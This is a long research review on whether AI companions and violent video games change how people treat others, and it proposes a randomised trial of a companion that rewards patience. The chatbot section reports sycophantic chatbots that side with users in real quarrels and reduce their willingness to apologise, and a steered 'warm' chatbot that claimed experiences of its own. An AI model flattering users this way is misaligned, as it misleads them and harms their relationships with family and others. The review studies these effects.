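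In a registered report, Przybylski and Weinstein found that violent play had a correlation of 0.01 with aggressive behaviour after adjustment (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.10). They conclude that violent play has no measurable effect on aggression in everyday life.

That claim is too strong. They planned the study to detect a correlation of 0.20, and they can confidently rule that out, but their interval includes both Prescott and colleagues' 0.08 and Ferguson's 0.06.

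They also adjusted for the teenagers' own ratings of how aggressive they are in general, which could have hidden a real effect if games had raised those ratings. Without any adjustment, the correlation was 0.08. This isn't good evidence for an effect of violence either, since time spent on games of all kinds correlated slightly more strongly with aggression (0.11).

The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether any effect lasts. Przybylski and Weinstein themselves recommend following it up with several waves of surveys, analysed with random-intercept models.

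### Two months of Grand Theft Auto

An experiment by Kühn and colleagues comes much closer to testing durability. They randomly assigned 90 adults who seldom played video games to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, the life simulation *The Sims 3*, or nothing. *Grand Theft Auto V* rewards violence, which players use to advance. The researchers asked both gaming groups to play for at least half an hour a day for eight weeks. The *Grand Theft Auto V* group averaged 35 hours in total and the *Sims* group 32. Everyone took a long series of tests before and after the eight weeks, and again two months later.

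The researchers ran 208 tests, four comparisons for each of 52 outcomes. They would have expected about ten significant results by chance, and they found eight. Only three of those suggested harm, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

On the word completion task, the share of aggressive words in the *Grand Theft Auto* group rose from 0.11 to 0.19 and was still 0.19 two months later. The group that played nothing changed almost identically, from 0.12 to 0.19 and then 0.18. The *Sims* group changed less, from 0.15 to 0.17 and then 0.16. Without the group that played nothing, the difference between the two game groups would have looked like a lasting effect of violence.

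The trial was small, however. Only 25, 24 and 28 people remained in the three groups after eight weeks, and fewer came back for the follow-up. Here are the approximate chances that each study would find a significant result if the true correlation were 0.20, close to Anderson and colleagues' estimate, or 0.08, Prescott and colleagues' adjusted one:

| Study | People compared | True r of 0.20 | True r of 0.08 |
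|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues | Over 17,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Przybylski and Weinstein | 1,004 | Over 99% | 72% |
| Kühn and colleagues, after eight weeks | 49 | 50% | 12% |
| Kühn and colleagues, two months later | 39 | 41% | 10% |

The trial's figures are for the comparison between the two games, with a person's repeated scores assumed to correlate at 0.68, the average in the data. Kühn and colleagues calculated, more optimistically, that each test could detect a correlation as small as 0.16. But they seem to have used all three groups in that calculation, while each test compared only two.

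The trial is therefore weak evidence against a small effect, and not especially strong evidence against a moderate one. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, which defends the violent-game hypothesis, likewise argues that some studies will inevitably miss an effect that is not typically large. The trial does make a large change in adults unlikely. We don't know whether children would respond the same way, and the habit view predicts that they would change more.

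Kühn and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which people played for several weeks. In one, people who played a violent online game for four weeks did not become more aggressive in their beliefs or social interactions. In the other, participants played an earlier *Grand Theft Auto* game for 12 hours over three weeks, and the only change was a limited increase in approval of violence. The researchers had not measured this attitude beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start.

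### Crime after game releases

Serious violence is too rare to study well in a few hundred people, but police records cover whole countries. Petrova (2026), in *Violent video games do not drive real-world crime, national data shows*, describes a 2015 analysis of US statistics by Patrick Markey and colleagues. They found that violent crime did not surge when people played more, and that homicides and aggravated assaults sometimes fell.

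But other things change at the same time as game sales. Many games come out before Christmas, when the weather also keeps people at home. To address this, the economists Scott Cunningham, Benjamin Engelstätter and Michael Ward used expert reviews in *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (2016), because a good review increases a game's sales but has no obvious connection to that week's crime. They found no evidence that violent games increased violent crime, and some sign that the games reduced it.

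Crime can fall after a game is released even if the game makes its players more violent, because people who are at home playing can't get into fights outside bars. Economists call this voluntary incapacitation. Suppose a new game makes its players 5% more likely to commit an assault in any hour they spend out, but they spend 10% fewer hours out. Assaults by players would then fall by 5.5%, since 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945.

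The two effects should become distinguishable once people lose interest in the game, because they would go out again with any new disposition they had acquired. Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna looked for something similar with films in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009). Assaults fell on days when more people went to see violent films, and there was no sign of an increase over the following three weeks. But one film is much less exposure than months of play. *What two decades of psychology research say about Grand Theft Auto* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 13-year wait for *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which came out in November 2026. The game offers a better opportunity to separate the effects, provided that researchers keep counting assaults after the excitement has died down.

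A companion could hide a change in the same way. If the man spends his evenings chatting with it, he will have fewer arguments with other people, whether or not his patience has changed. Researchers would need to look at how he behaves in each conversation with his sister, as well as how often they quarrel.

### What the American Psychological Association concluded

In 2015, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) reported a "consistent relation" between violent games and more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and less empathy and helping. According to the APA's press release, published on PsyPost as *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015), the task force found too little evidence to say whether the relation extended to criminal violence. The APA adopted a resolution based on the report.

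Politicians and journalists nevertheless cited the resolution as evidence that games cause mass shootings. The APA's own media psychology division (Division 46) objected in *Societal Violence and Video Games* (2017) that such claims had little scientific support and could distract people from known causes of violence. When the APA revised the resolution in 2020, it still described a small, reliable association between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but warned against extending this finding to violence.

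Some readers then made the opposite mistake. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported that, in the APA's view, there is no causal link between violent games and violent behaviour. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) quotes the APA as saying only that there is not enough evidence for one. The APA does not appear to have revised its position on violent games since.

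For AI companions, yelling is a more relevant outcome than crime. A chatbot might make the man more likely to shout at his sister, but hardly anyone worries that it will lead him to assault her. The APA still sees a link between violent games and this kind of behaviour, though the evidence comes largely from experiments that ended within the hour and surveys of people who were still playing.

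## What experiments with chatbots and voice agents show about conduct

Much like research on games, research on chatbots is split between short experiments that measure something close to conduct but end within the hour, and trials that last for weeks but mostly rely on people's reports of how they feel. None of the studies below follows one kind of conduct through all four steps, from the reward to a lasting change in how people treat each other, though some test one or two steps well. This section starts with the third step, carry-over, because researchers observed it directly in an experiment with children.

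### A made-up word

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, taught 22 children aged five to ten to use a nonsense word, "bungo". An animated character on a tablet chatted with each child and explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. From then on, its speech regularly slowed and stayed slow until the child said the word. A researcher in another room secretly supplied the character's replies, so the conversation was probably livelier than voice assistants of the time could manage.

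Each child then talked to a second character, to a parent and to an unfamiliar researcher, who all slowed down on purpose. Nobody reminded the child of the word. The researchers also asked parents to repeat the test at home within a day and report what happened.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A second character | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% |
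| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |

The experiment had no control group, but it hardly needed one to show carry-over, because no child would have said "bungo" to a parent without learning it in the laboratory. A control group would have helped show whether children pick up such words more or less readily from a machine than from a person.

The character returned to normal speed when a child said the word and otherwise stayed slow, so the contingency between word and reward was 1. But most of the children probably didn't start using the word because of the reward. Fourteen of the 22 said it the first time the character slowed down, before it had ever worked for them, so they were following an instruction. Parents also seem to have sped up when they heard the word. Because it kept working with people, the experiment can't show what the children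 would have done once it stopped working.

The share of children who said "bungo" to their parents at home was three times the share who said it to the researcher in the laboratory. If the laboratory had cued the word, as gyms seemed to cue the students' exercise, the researcher should have heard it more often than the parents did. The researcher slowed down for only three questions, and always after the parent's turn, so a lack of opportunity could explain part of the gap. But eight of the 19 children said "bungo" the first time their parent slowed down, which is already more than double the share who said it to the researcher.

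Most of the children who said the word to a parent (11 of 13) treated it as a game. One girl laughingly told her mother that she knew her mother was not a robot, then tried "bungo" on her anyway. Several parents called it an inside joke. These children knew which conversations were with machines and still used the word with people, so knowing the difference doesn't necessarily keep conduct inside the app. But a word that children share mainly with their families is not yet a disposition, which should show up with strangers too. If the man's patience carried over in the same way, he might be more patient with his sister but not with a slow cashier.

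This is an early result from a single session, and saying one word takes almost no effort, whereas patience takes effort every time. Some older evidence suggests that machines can teach more useful social behaviour. Hiniker and colleagues describe an experiment in which a social robot led autistic children to speak and interact more with other people than a comparison activity did. In another, autistic people who practised social skills with an animated agent became more skilful than those who did not. As with PEACH, though, the training was meant for use away from the machine, and it taught a skill rather than a disposition.

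### Politeness and rudeness

Some parents worry that voice assistants teach children bad conversational habits, and Hiniker and colleagues report that other researchers have called for a "politeness mode" in response. Amazon and Google both introduced similar features in 2018, with assistants that thank a child for asking nicely. Because the reward depends on the child being polite, these features are a much better model of a companion that rewards patience than the use of a nonsense word like "bungo".

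It would also be harder to study. Children hear "please" every day, so a child who starts saying it at dinner may have learned it from the assistant, a teacher, or a parent who bought the assistant because they value manners. Researchers would have to turn the feature on in some homes and not others, chosen at random, then record how the children talk to people when the assistant is out of the room.

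The evidence on rudeness shows only that contact with a machine can make people harsher for a short time. People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more negative emails than those who had praised it, and Tey and colleagues found that people judged others' work more harshly after working with an AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites an experiment by Kim and McGill in which people who watched a video of a robot dancing were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than those who watched a robot moving objects.

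The viewers had not spoken to the robot or received any reward from it, but Kim and McGill's result suggests a second way that AI could change how users treat people. Guingrich and Graziano argue that people who see an AI as humanlike come to treat others the way they treat the AI, so a user who is kind to his chatbot should not treat people worse as a result. But seeing a machine as nearly human may also make people seem a little like machines, even to a user who is always polite to his chatbot.

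### One conversation about a quarrel

Experiments on advice about quarrels are closer to the case of the man and his sister. Cheng and colleagues ran three, all preregistered, with 2,405 Americans in total.

In the first two, participants imagined being the person at the centre of one of four disputes, all adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had decided against the poster. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Then they rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they would be to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The average ratings here are approximate, worked back from the published differences and percentages:

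| Experiment | Participants | Willingness to repair after disapproval | After approval | Fall | Rise in feeling in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 28% | 62% |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's supposed author varied | 801 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 21% | 43% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 10% | 25% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, probably because people who imagine a dispute know only what the researchers have told them, so one confident reply can easily sway them. Someone who has really fallen out with his sister has known her for years and has probably made up his mind about the quarrel before he opens the app. The researchers also chose imagined disputes in which the user was at fault, whereas users in the real disputes may not have been.

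The live chat is therefore the best guide to ordinary use. The fall of half a point corresponds to a d of about 0.26. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one whose chatbot had disapproved would be more willing to make up about 57% of the time. These figures are for intentions, and the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled suggest that behaviour changes by a little over half as much, which would make the d for actual apologies about 0.14.

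One exploratory result comes closer to measuring behaviour. Participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval. But in the imagined disputes, at least, there was nobody to send the letter to, so apologising had no consequences.

The first two experiments also tested whether it matters how human the adviser seems. Approval was no more influential in a warm, informal tone than in a machine-like one. Participants were influenced about equally whether they believed a person or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the person more. Regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human may therefore do little to weaken its advice. These results don't refute Guingrich and Graziano's theory, which is about people carrying over the way they *treat* an AI,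 whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants carried over the AI's opinion of them.

For the same reason, these experiments test persuasion, not rewards for behaviour in an app. They suggest that a chatbot's verdict can change how someone intends to treat another person, at least in one quarrel on one day.

### Whether approval or disapproval made the difference

Every participant in those experiments received either approval or disapproval, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether approval made people stubborn, disapproval made them sorry, or both.

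Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral version in a separate preregistered study of 1,099 participants. They wanted to know whether flattery had made people less satisfied with their friends by making them think worse of those friends. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral version, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

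The two sets of results could both be right, despite appearing to conflict, if they come from comparing different groups. Suppose, using invented figures, that willingness to apologise averages 4.9 after disapproval, 4.5 after a neutral reply and 4.4 after approval. Cheng's team, comparing disapproval with approval, would find a drop of 0.5. A team that compared only the neutral reply with approval would find a drop of 0.1, which is too small to detect even with a thousand people. Most of the drop found by Cheng's team would then come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise.

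The size of the blame study makes something like this fairly plausible. If participants were split evenly between the two versions, the study had about a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the live chat. So if approval alone had produced that effect, and blame moved as much as willingness to apologise, Ibrahim's team would almost certainly have seen it. The three-week flattery study also supports this, since participants who got approval ended it no less intellectually humble than those who got neutral replies.

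It is uncertain whether the man would blame his sister more, though, because the two teams measured different things. He could decide that he was entitled to hang up and that she had done nothing wrong by ringing. He would then see no reason to apologise, but would not blame her more. Feeling in the right is a judgement about oneself, so approval of a person's actions could well change it without changing their view of anyone else.

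Cheng's team might also reply that neutrality is hard to achieve, because people tend to hear a neutral reply as mild approval. Comparing flattery with mild approval would then understate its harm. This objection is weaker here than usual because Ibrahim and colleagues passed each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove any validating language, and checked that participants noticed the difference between the versions.

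The right comparison depends on what the user would have done without the flattering chatbot. If he would have asked a blunt friend, who would have told him to ring back and apologise, the right comparison is between approval and disapproval, and flattery leaves him worse off. If he would have asked a more careful chatbot, the right comparison is between approval and neutrality, and flattery probably leaves him only slightly worse off. He might also have asked nobody and brooded about it, but neither the three experiments nor the blame study had a group like that.

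### Three weeks of Replika or Wordle

Single conversations can't show what months of evenings with a companion would do. The longer trials come closer, though they measure something else.

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering satisfaction with friends, family and community), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

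With about 78 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.45. It had only about a 25% chance of detecting one the size of the drop in satisfaction in the three-week flattery study (d = 0.20). The result therefore rules out little beyond a dramatic change in most users.

Replika and the control group's word games both had game-like interfaces and gave non-monetary rewards for taking part. This kept the two activities similar, which was sensible for a study of companionship. But any effect of collecting rewards would have been present in both groups and cancelled out in the comparison.

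One difference was that the Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and again after two (1.95 against 1.46 on a 5-point scale in the first week), but this difference was no longer significant by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people who used a chatbot socially every day increasingly said that they liked spending time with other people. Both findings could mean that talking to a chatbot makes people want more human company. But participants in the Replika trial were asked whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so higher scores could also mean that those needs were going unmet.

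The trial's main positive finding is that the more humanlike people found Replika, the more they believed it had affected their relationships, usually for the better (a rank correlation of 0.52). On the social health scale, however, they looked no different from other participants. The control group, which played word games, showed a similar pattern. People who attributed more of a mind to the games also credited them with a greater effect on their social lives (0.33). Word games are unlikely to have improved relationships by seeming to have minds. A simpler explanation is that some people give high ratings on both kinds of question, which probably accounts for part of the correlation among Replika users too.

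Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a final survey. Only 22% of the Replika group had used the app since the trial, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. Replika's levels and coins therefore did not keep most of these users coming back once the researchers stopped paying them to. The survey also repeated the questions about social health, and the answers could have shown whether anything had changed after people stopped, but the paper reports only the figures for continued use.

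### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

A much larger trial varied how companionable the chatbot was. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the same chatbot by adding or subtracting this direction in measured amounts. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, confided in the user and claimed to have had its own experiences. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The design called for half the conversations to be about emotional topics and half about political ones.

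The warmer versions made people more attached. Their users scored about 6 points higher out of 100 than users of the colder versions, both on sadness when conversations ended and on wanting AI companionship in future. The two groups scored practically the same on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10). Unlike the Replika trial, this one was precise enough to make even a small average effect on that measure unlikely.

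It is also close to an experimental test of Guingrich and Graziano's theory, because warmth changed how conscious AI seemed to people by about 11 points out of 100. If that impression affects how people get on with each other, we might expect the social score to differ too, but it barely did. The test isn't conclusive, because an 11-point shift may be too small to have visible consequences. The score also measures how connected people feel, so it could miss a change in conduct, such as the man becoming more curt with his sister without feeling lonelier.

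Warmth also became less rewarding with time. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. This is a problem for the habit view, which requires the reward to keep working over hundreds of repetitions. But participants' attachment did not fade with their enjoyment, so perhaps a reply can keep encouraging a habit after the pleasure has worn off. The researchers set the level of warmth in advance, so users could not earn a warmer version by being kind or lose it by being rude.

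The trial included one measure of real behaviour. At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues compared them with 1,506 other people who had talked to one of the versions only once. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group did so. People who have talked to a chatbot for a month are apparently more courteous to it, but the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so something else may have differed between them. Courtesy did not depend simply on warmth, because the coldest version also received many goodbyes. The researchers did not record whether participants became more courteous to people.

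In the single-session group, people who had talked to a warm version of the AI were no keener on AI companionship a month later than people who had talked to a cold one. The unwillingness to apologise that Cheng's team measured may fade in the same way, but a temporary effect can still have lasting consequences. If a chatbot talks a man out of ringing his sister back this week, they may still not be speaking in three months, even if his character hasn't changed.

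### Why heavier use and worse outcomes go together

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues is the source of a common claim that heavy chatbot use harms people's social lives. It randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. But participants who *chose* to use it for longer did worse on all four measures.

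Only the first result comes from random assignment, so the second could appear even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Suppose 20 of every 100 participants have a bad month, perhaps because of a break-up, and they chat for 15 minutes a day and end up with a loneliness score of 3 out of 4. The other 80 have an ordinary month, chat for 5 minutes a day and score 2. Heavy users would then be a point lonelier than light users. Fang's team adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't account for a break-up in the second week.

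The real associations were much smaller than in this example. Guingrich and Graziano report associations of no more than about 0.06, and add that the trial had no group without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but the same might have happened to people who did crosswords instead.

Fang's trial offers a better, though rough, test of whether extra use does harm. People in the voice conditions spent more time with the chatbot than people in the text condition, and because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, break-ups and bad months can't explain the difference. If the extra time did harm, the voice groups should have ended up worse off, but they were not significantly worse off. The test is weak if voice added only a minute or two a day, and it could mislead if talking aloud has some benefit that offset the harm.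 Still, the result doesn't support the idea that extra time itself does harm.

Other trials avoided the problem by assigning people to use a chatbot or not. The Replika trial found no significant effect on loneliness, although it could easily have missed a small one. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI assistants became a little less lonely. Those participants already used AI daily, so it may have had more time to replace the people they used to ask than it did in Fang's four-week study.

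### Which steps each study tests

None of these studies rewarded one kind of conduct in an app and later measured the same conduct in people's dealings with each other. Each covers part of the route:

| Study | Did it reward particular conduct? | Did it measure that conduct in the app? | What did it measure about other people? | Did it test whether a change lasts once the reward stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
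| Hiniker and colleagues | Yes, but it also told children what to say | Yes, and all 22 learned the word | Whether children said the word to a parent or a stranger | No, the word went on working |
| Cheng and colleagues, three experiments | No, the replies judged past actions | No | Willingness to repair one quarrel | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, blame study | No | No | Blame and perspective-taking | No |
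| Fang and colleagues | No | No, only time spent | Self-reported loneliness and socialising | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | No, both groups got rewards for taking part | No, only days of use | Self-reported social health and relationships | Only for use of the app |
| Kirk and colleagues | No, the researchers set the warmth in advance | No, but it counted goodbyes to the chatbot | Self-reported loneliness and connection | Only after a single session |

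The four steps have to hold for the same conduct, so we can't establish the whole route by combining different rows, taking carry-over from the children and growing courtesy from the goodbyes. A word that children enjoy shouting at their parents may carry over because it is fun and takes no effort. Listening to a long story on a Sunday evening is neither fun nor effortless, so it may not carry over in the same way.

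## A study that could settle the question

To follow one kind of conduct through all four steps, researchers would have to reward it in an app, check that users did more of it there, take the app away, and observe how those users treat people. The hypothetical trial described here would follow patience and courtesy in this way. Most of its parts come from existing studies.

### Three arms

The researchers recruit adults who seldom use AI for company. These should not be hard to find. In the sample of British adults that Kirk and colleagues recruited, 33% had turned to AI for company or emotional support at least once in the previous year, but only 8% did so every week. However, the researchers can learn little from this trial about people who have used AI this way for years, the group that changed most in Zhao and colleagues' experiment when they gave AI up. A computer then assigns each participant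 at random to one of three arms.

In the contingent arm, participants chat by text with a companion for ten minutes on five evenings a week, for twelve weeks. The companion tests their patience by misunderstanding a question, repeating itself or telling a long-winded story. A second language model, which participants never see, scores each of their messages for patience and courtesy. The companion replies warmly to patient messages and civilly but flatly to impatient ones.

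In the yoked arm, each participant has a partner in the contingent arm, whom he never meets. The software records which of the partner's messages got a warm reply and repeats that sequence for the yoked participant a day later. If the partner earned warmth with his third, fourth and ninth messages, the yoked participant gets warm replies to his own third, fourth and ninth, even if he has just been rude to the companion. Both receive the same amount of warmth at the same points in the conversation, but only the partner can influence it.

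Participants in the third arm have no companion and answer the same questionnaires. They get no substitute activity, such as the word games that Guingrich and Graziano used, because those games also reward players.

Kirk's team has already built a tool for varying warmth, and users can't easily override it with their own instructions. On its scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), people liked a setting of about 0.5 best, so the warm replies should use that.

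| Comparison | What differs between the arms | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent with yoked | Whether warmth depends on patience | The effect of rewarding patience |
| Yoked with no companion | Whether the participant has a warm companion | The effect of the company itself, through expectations, lost time with people or anything else |
| Contingent with no companion | Both | The overall effect of such an app on its users |

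The first comparison works only if the companions are otherwise alike. A companion that urged the man to be patient with his sister would be persuading him, so neither version gives advice about quarrels or mentions patience. Neither displays an affection score, because seeing one would make the hypothesis easy to guess.

### A flaw in yoking

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that a yoked control can create a false difference between the arms. Suppose half of users respond strongly to warmth and the other half hardly notice it. In the contingent arm, the responsive users soon learn what earns warmth and get it for 90% of their messages, while the others get it for 50%. Each yoked user gets whatever their partner in the contingent arm earned, so both types of yoked user average 70%.

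Suppose that each percentage point of warmth raises a responsive user's mood by one unit and has no effect on anyone else's. The average gain is 45 units in the contingent arm (half of 90) and 35 in the yoked arm (half of 70). Contingent users would be more cheerful, and perhaps more patient with their sisters, only because more of the warmth went to responsive users.

The researchers can have the companion reply warmly when a message is more patient than the median of that user's previous 20. All users then get warm replies to about half of their messages, however strongly they respond to the reward, and even rude users can earn them. The rule works less well for users who already get the highest patience score, because they can't exceed their own median.

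### Why the trial rewards good conduct

A trial that rewarded cruelty would more directly test what worries people about AI companions. But if it worked, it would harm the participants' families and colleagues, who never agreed to take part. Rewarding patience avoids this problem, because if the trial works, participants become better listeners to their families.

A result about patience might not hold for bad conduct. The warmth of the man's sister may keep him patient after the app is gone, but she may hang up if he is rude, so rudeness could fade even if patience lasts. However, rudeness takes less effort than patience, so it could spread more easily. A null result for patience would not prove that an app that rewards jealousy is harmless.

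The yoked arm provides some evidence about bad conduct without anyone having to reward it. In this arm, the companion is as warm to rude users as to polite ones, as many commercial chatbots roughly are. Researchers can see whether yoked users become ruder in the app over the twelve weeks, and whether they later treat people more rudely than participants who had no companion do.

### Three outcomes

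The first outcome is users' conduct in the app, which the software records. If contingent users don't become more patient in the app than yoked users, warmth didn't work as a reward for patience, and the trial can't test carry-over. This could well happen, since the extra appeal of a warm chatbot faded over the month in Kirk's trial. But each participant's chatbot in that trial stayed equally warm throughout, and warmth may keep its appeal longer when it varies.

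For the second outcome, each participant names two people he speaks to most weeks. These two people report what he did in the past fortnight, such as how often he interrupted them. Participants don't know that the trial has two kinds of companion, so their friends can't know it either. But friends may well find out whether a participant has a companion at all, which makes their ratings less trustworthy in comparisons with the third arm.

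The third outcome is how participants treat strangers, tested with unannounced calls and messages that they agreed to at the start. At each measurement point, three strangers call on different days and a fourth sends a rambling text message. One caller might think he has reached a garden centre and spend several minutes explaining what is wrong with his hedge. Assessors who don't know which arm the participant is in listen to the recordings and use a rule fixed in advance to score how soon and how politely the participant interrupts. The callers should be human, because a participant who suspected a synthetic voice would be showing how they treat machines. If contingent users are more patient than yoked users by text but not on the phone, the result favours the sceptical view over the habit view.

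Callers matter because people adjust their behaviour when they know what researchers expect. In two experiments with 788 and 1,182 participants, reported in *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some people that the study aimed to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and others that it aimed to confirm that games have no effect. People who played more violent games scored as more aggressive in the second group but not in the first. Habitual players had apparently tried to make their hobby look good, and users who are fond of a companion might do the same. Contingent and yoked users should be equally fond and equally suspicious, so this would distort the comparison between them much less than a comparison of either group with the third arm.

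### When to measure

The researchers measure everything except conduct in the app at four points: before the trial starts, in the eleventh week, and three and twelve months after access stops. They avoid the twelfth week because the prospect of losing the companion may itself make people unhappy. In Kirk's trial, participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied what people wrote on Reddit when companies closed or restricted AI companions, and found immediate increases in anxious, stressed and suicidal language. Several of these reactions were stronger when the company gave users no help with the change. Researchers running the trial should therefore tell participants at the start when the companion will close, let them keep their conversations and say goodbye, and check on those who take it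 badly.

By three months, most of that distress should have passed. The twelve-month measurement shows whether an effect is fading or whether other people are now sustaining it. Participants may start using another companion in the meantime. A browser extension like the one Zhao's team used could detect this but might not prevent it. Even in that two-week study, only 81% of those who had to give up AI throughout and finished the study complied completely. The researchers should analyse all participants in their originally assigned arms, including those who start using another companion. If they dropped these people, random assignment would no longer keep the arms comparable.

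### The smallest effect that matters

A large enough trial can detect an effect too small for anyone to care about, so the researchers need to decide beforehand what would count. Here is what three small effects would mean if scores follow a bell curve and everyone shifts by the same amount:

| Effect (d) | Equivalent r | People more than two standard deviations above the old average | Chance that a random user outscores a random non-user |
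|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.28% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 2.56% | 51.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.87% | 52.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 3.59% | 55.6% |

A change of 0.05 standard deviations would be too small to notice in one person. But if companions made ten million users ruder by that amount, about 28,000 more of them would be exceptionally rude by today's standards, meaning more than two standard deviations above the current mean, assuming rudeness is normally distributed.

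Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that small effects also add up over one person's life. Their main example is a calculation by the psychologist Robert Abelson, who found that a baseball player's skill correlates at only 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat. A regular player has about 550 turns in a season, and by the end the difference between good and mediocre batters is worth millions of dollars. Someone who has 20 social encounters a day has 550 of them in less than a month.

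They also object to squaring correlations. Suppose a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The payout correlates at 0.45 with the nickel's toss and 0.89 with the dime's. Squaring these gives 20% and 80% of the variance, which makes the dime seem four times as important, though it is worth only twice as much. An effect that "explains 1% of the variance" is therefore less negligible than it sounds.

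But the batter keeps his skill all season, while a companion's effect may fade within weeks. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues argue in *Not all effects are indispensable* that anyone who calls a small effect important should say what would amplify it and what would counteract it. The sister's warmth could amplify the man's patience. Getting used to the companion's praise, or drifting back to his usual self, could counteract it. Measuring patience at three and twelve months would show whether the amplifying or the counteracting influences are stronger.

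Ferguson doubts that researchers can tell such small effects from noise. Everything in behavioural data tends to correlate with everything else, a tendency known as "crud". *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'* (2021), which he co-wrote, correlated delinquency in a large American survey with 15 variables that had little theoretical relevance to aggression. It also correlated conduct problems in a second large data set with 14 nonsensical variables. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, and some reached 0.10 or more. The paper recommends that researchers not treat correlations below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis. *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020) traces how researchers have used the idea of crud to discount tiny effects.

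This is a strong argument against reading much into a correlation of 0.06 in a survey, but a weaker one against a randomised trial. Nonsense variables correlate with delinquency because both depend on things like income and family background. Random assignment breaks those links, so an irrelevant variable can differ between the arms only by chance. It does not remove other sources of error, such as uneven dropout and participants guessing the hypothesis. Funder and Ozer themselves warn that small effects are more likely than large ones to be entirely due to such errors.

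The threshold should therefore depend on how well a comparison excludes them. For the comparison between contingent and yoked companions, where participants can't tell which they have, a d of 0.1 seems reasonable. That equals a correlation of 0.05, which Funder and Ozer call very small for single events but potentially consequential before long. Participants know whether they have a companion at all, so for comparisons with the third arm the researchers should use Ferguson's correlation of 0.10, which equals a d of 0.2.

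### How many people it would take

For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the usual 5% level, each arm needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Scoring participants before the trial reduces the number needed, because much of the difference between them in the eleventh week was already there at the start and the analysis can subtract it. If the earlier and later scores correlate at ρ, the trial needs 1 − ρ² times as many people. With Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 between single tests, the average of three calls before the trial would correlate at about 0.47 with the average of three later ones. Adding friends' ratings should raise this to around 0.5, which would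 cut the number of participants by a quarter.

Averaging also makes the effect easier to detect, because chance differences between calls partly cancel out. On the same assumption, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations on a single call becomes 0.10 on the average of three.

Dropout increases the number. In Kirk's trial 89% of participants completed the four weeks. In Zhao's experiment 80% reached the end and 71% answered a survey two weeks later. Hedrih's figures for Folk and Dunn's year-long study imply that 46% answered every survey. A loss of 30% by the three-month follow-up is a fair guess, with good pay:

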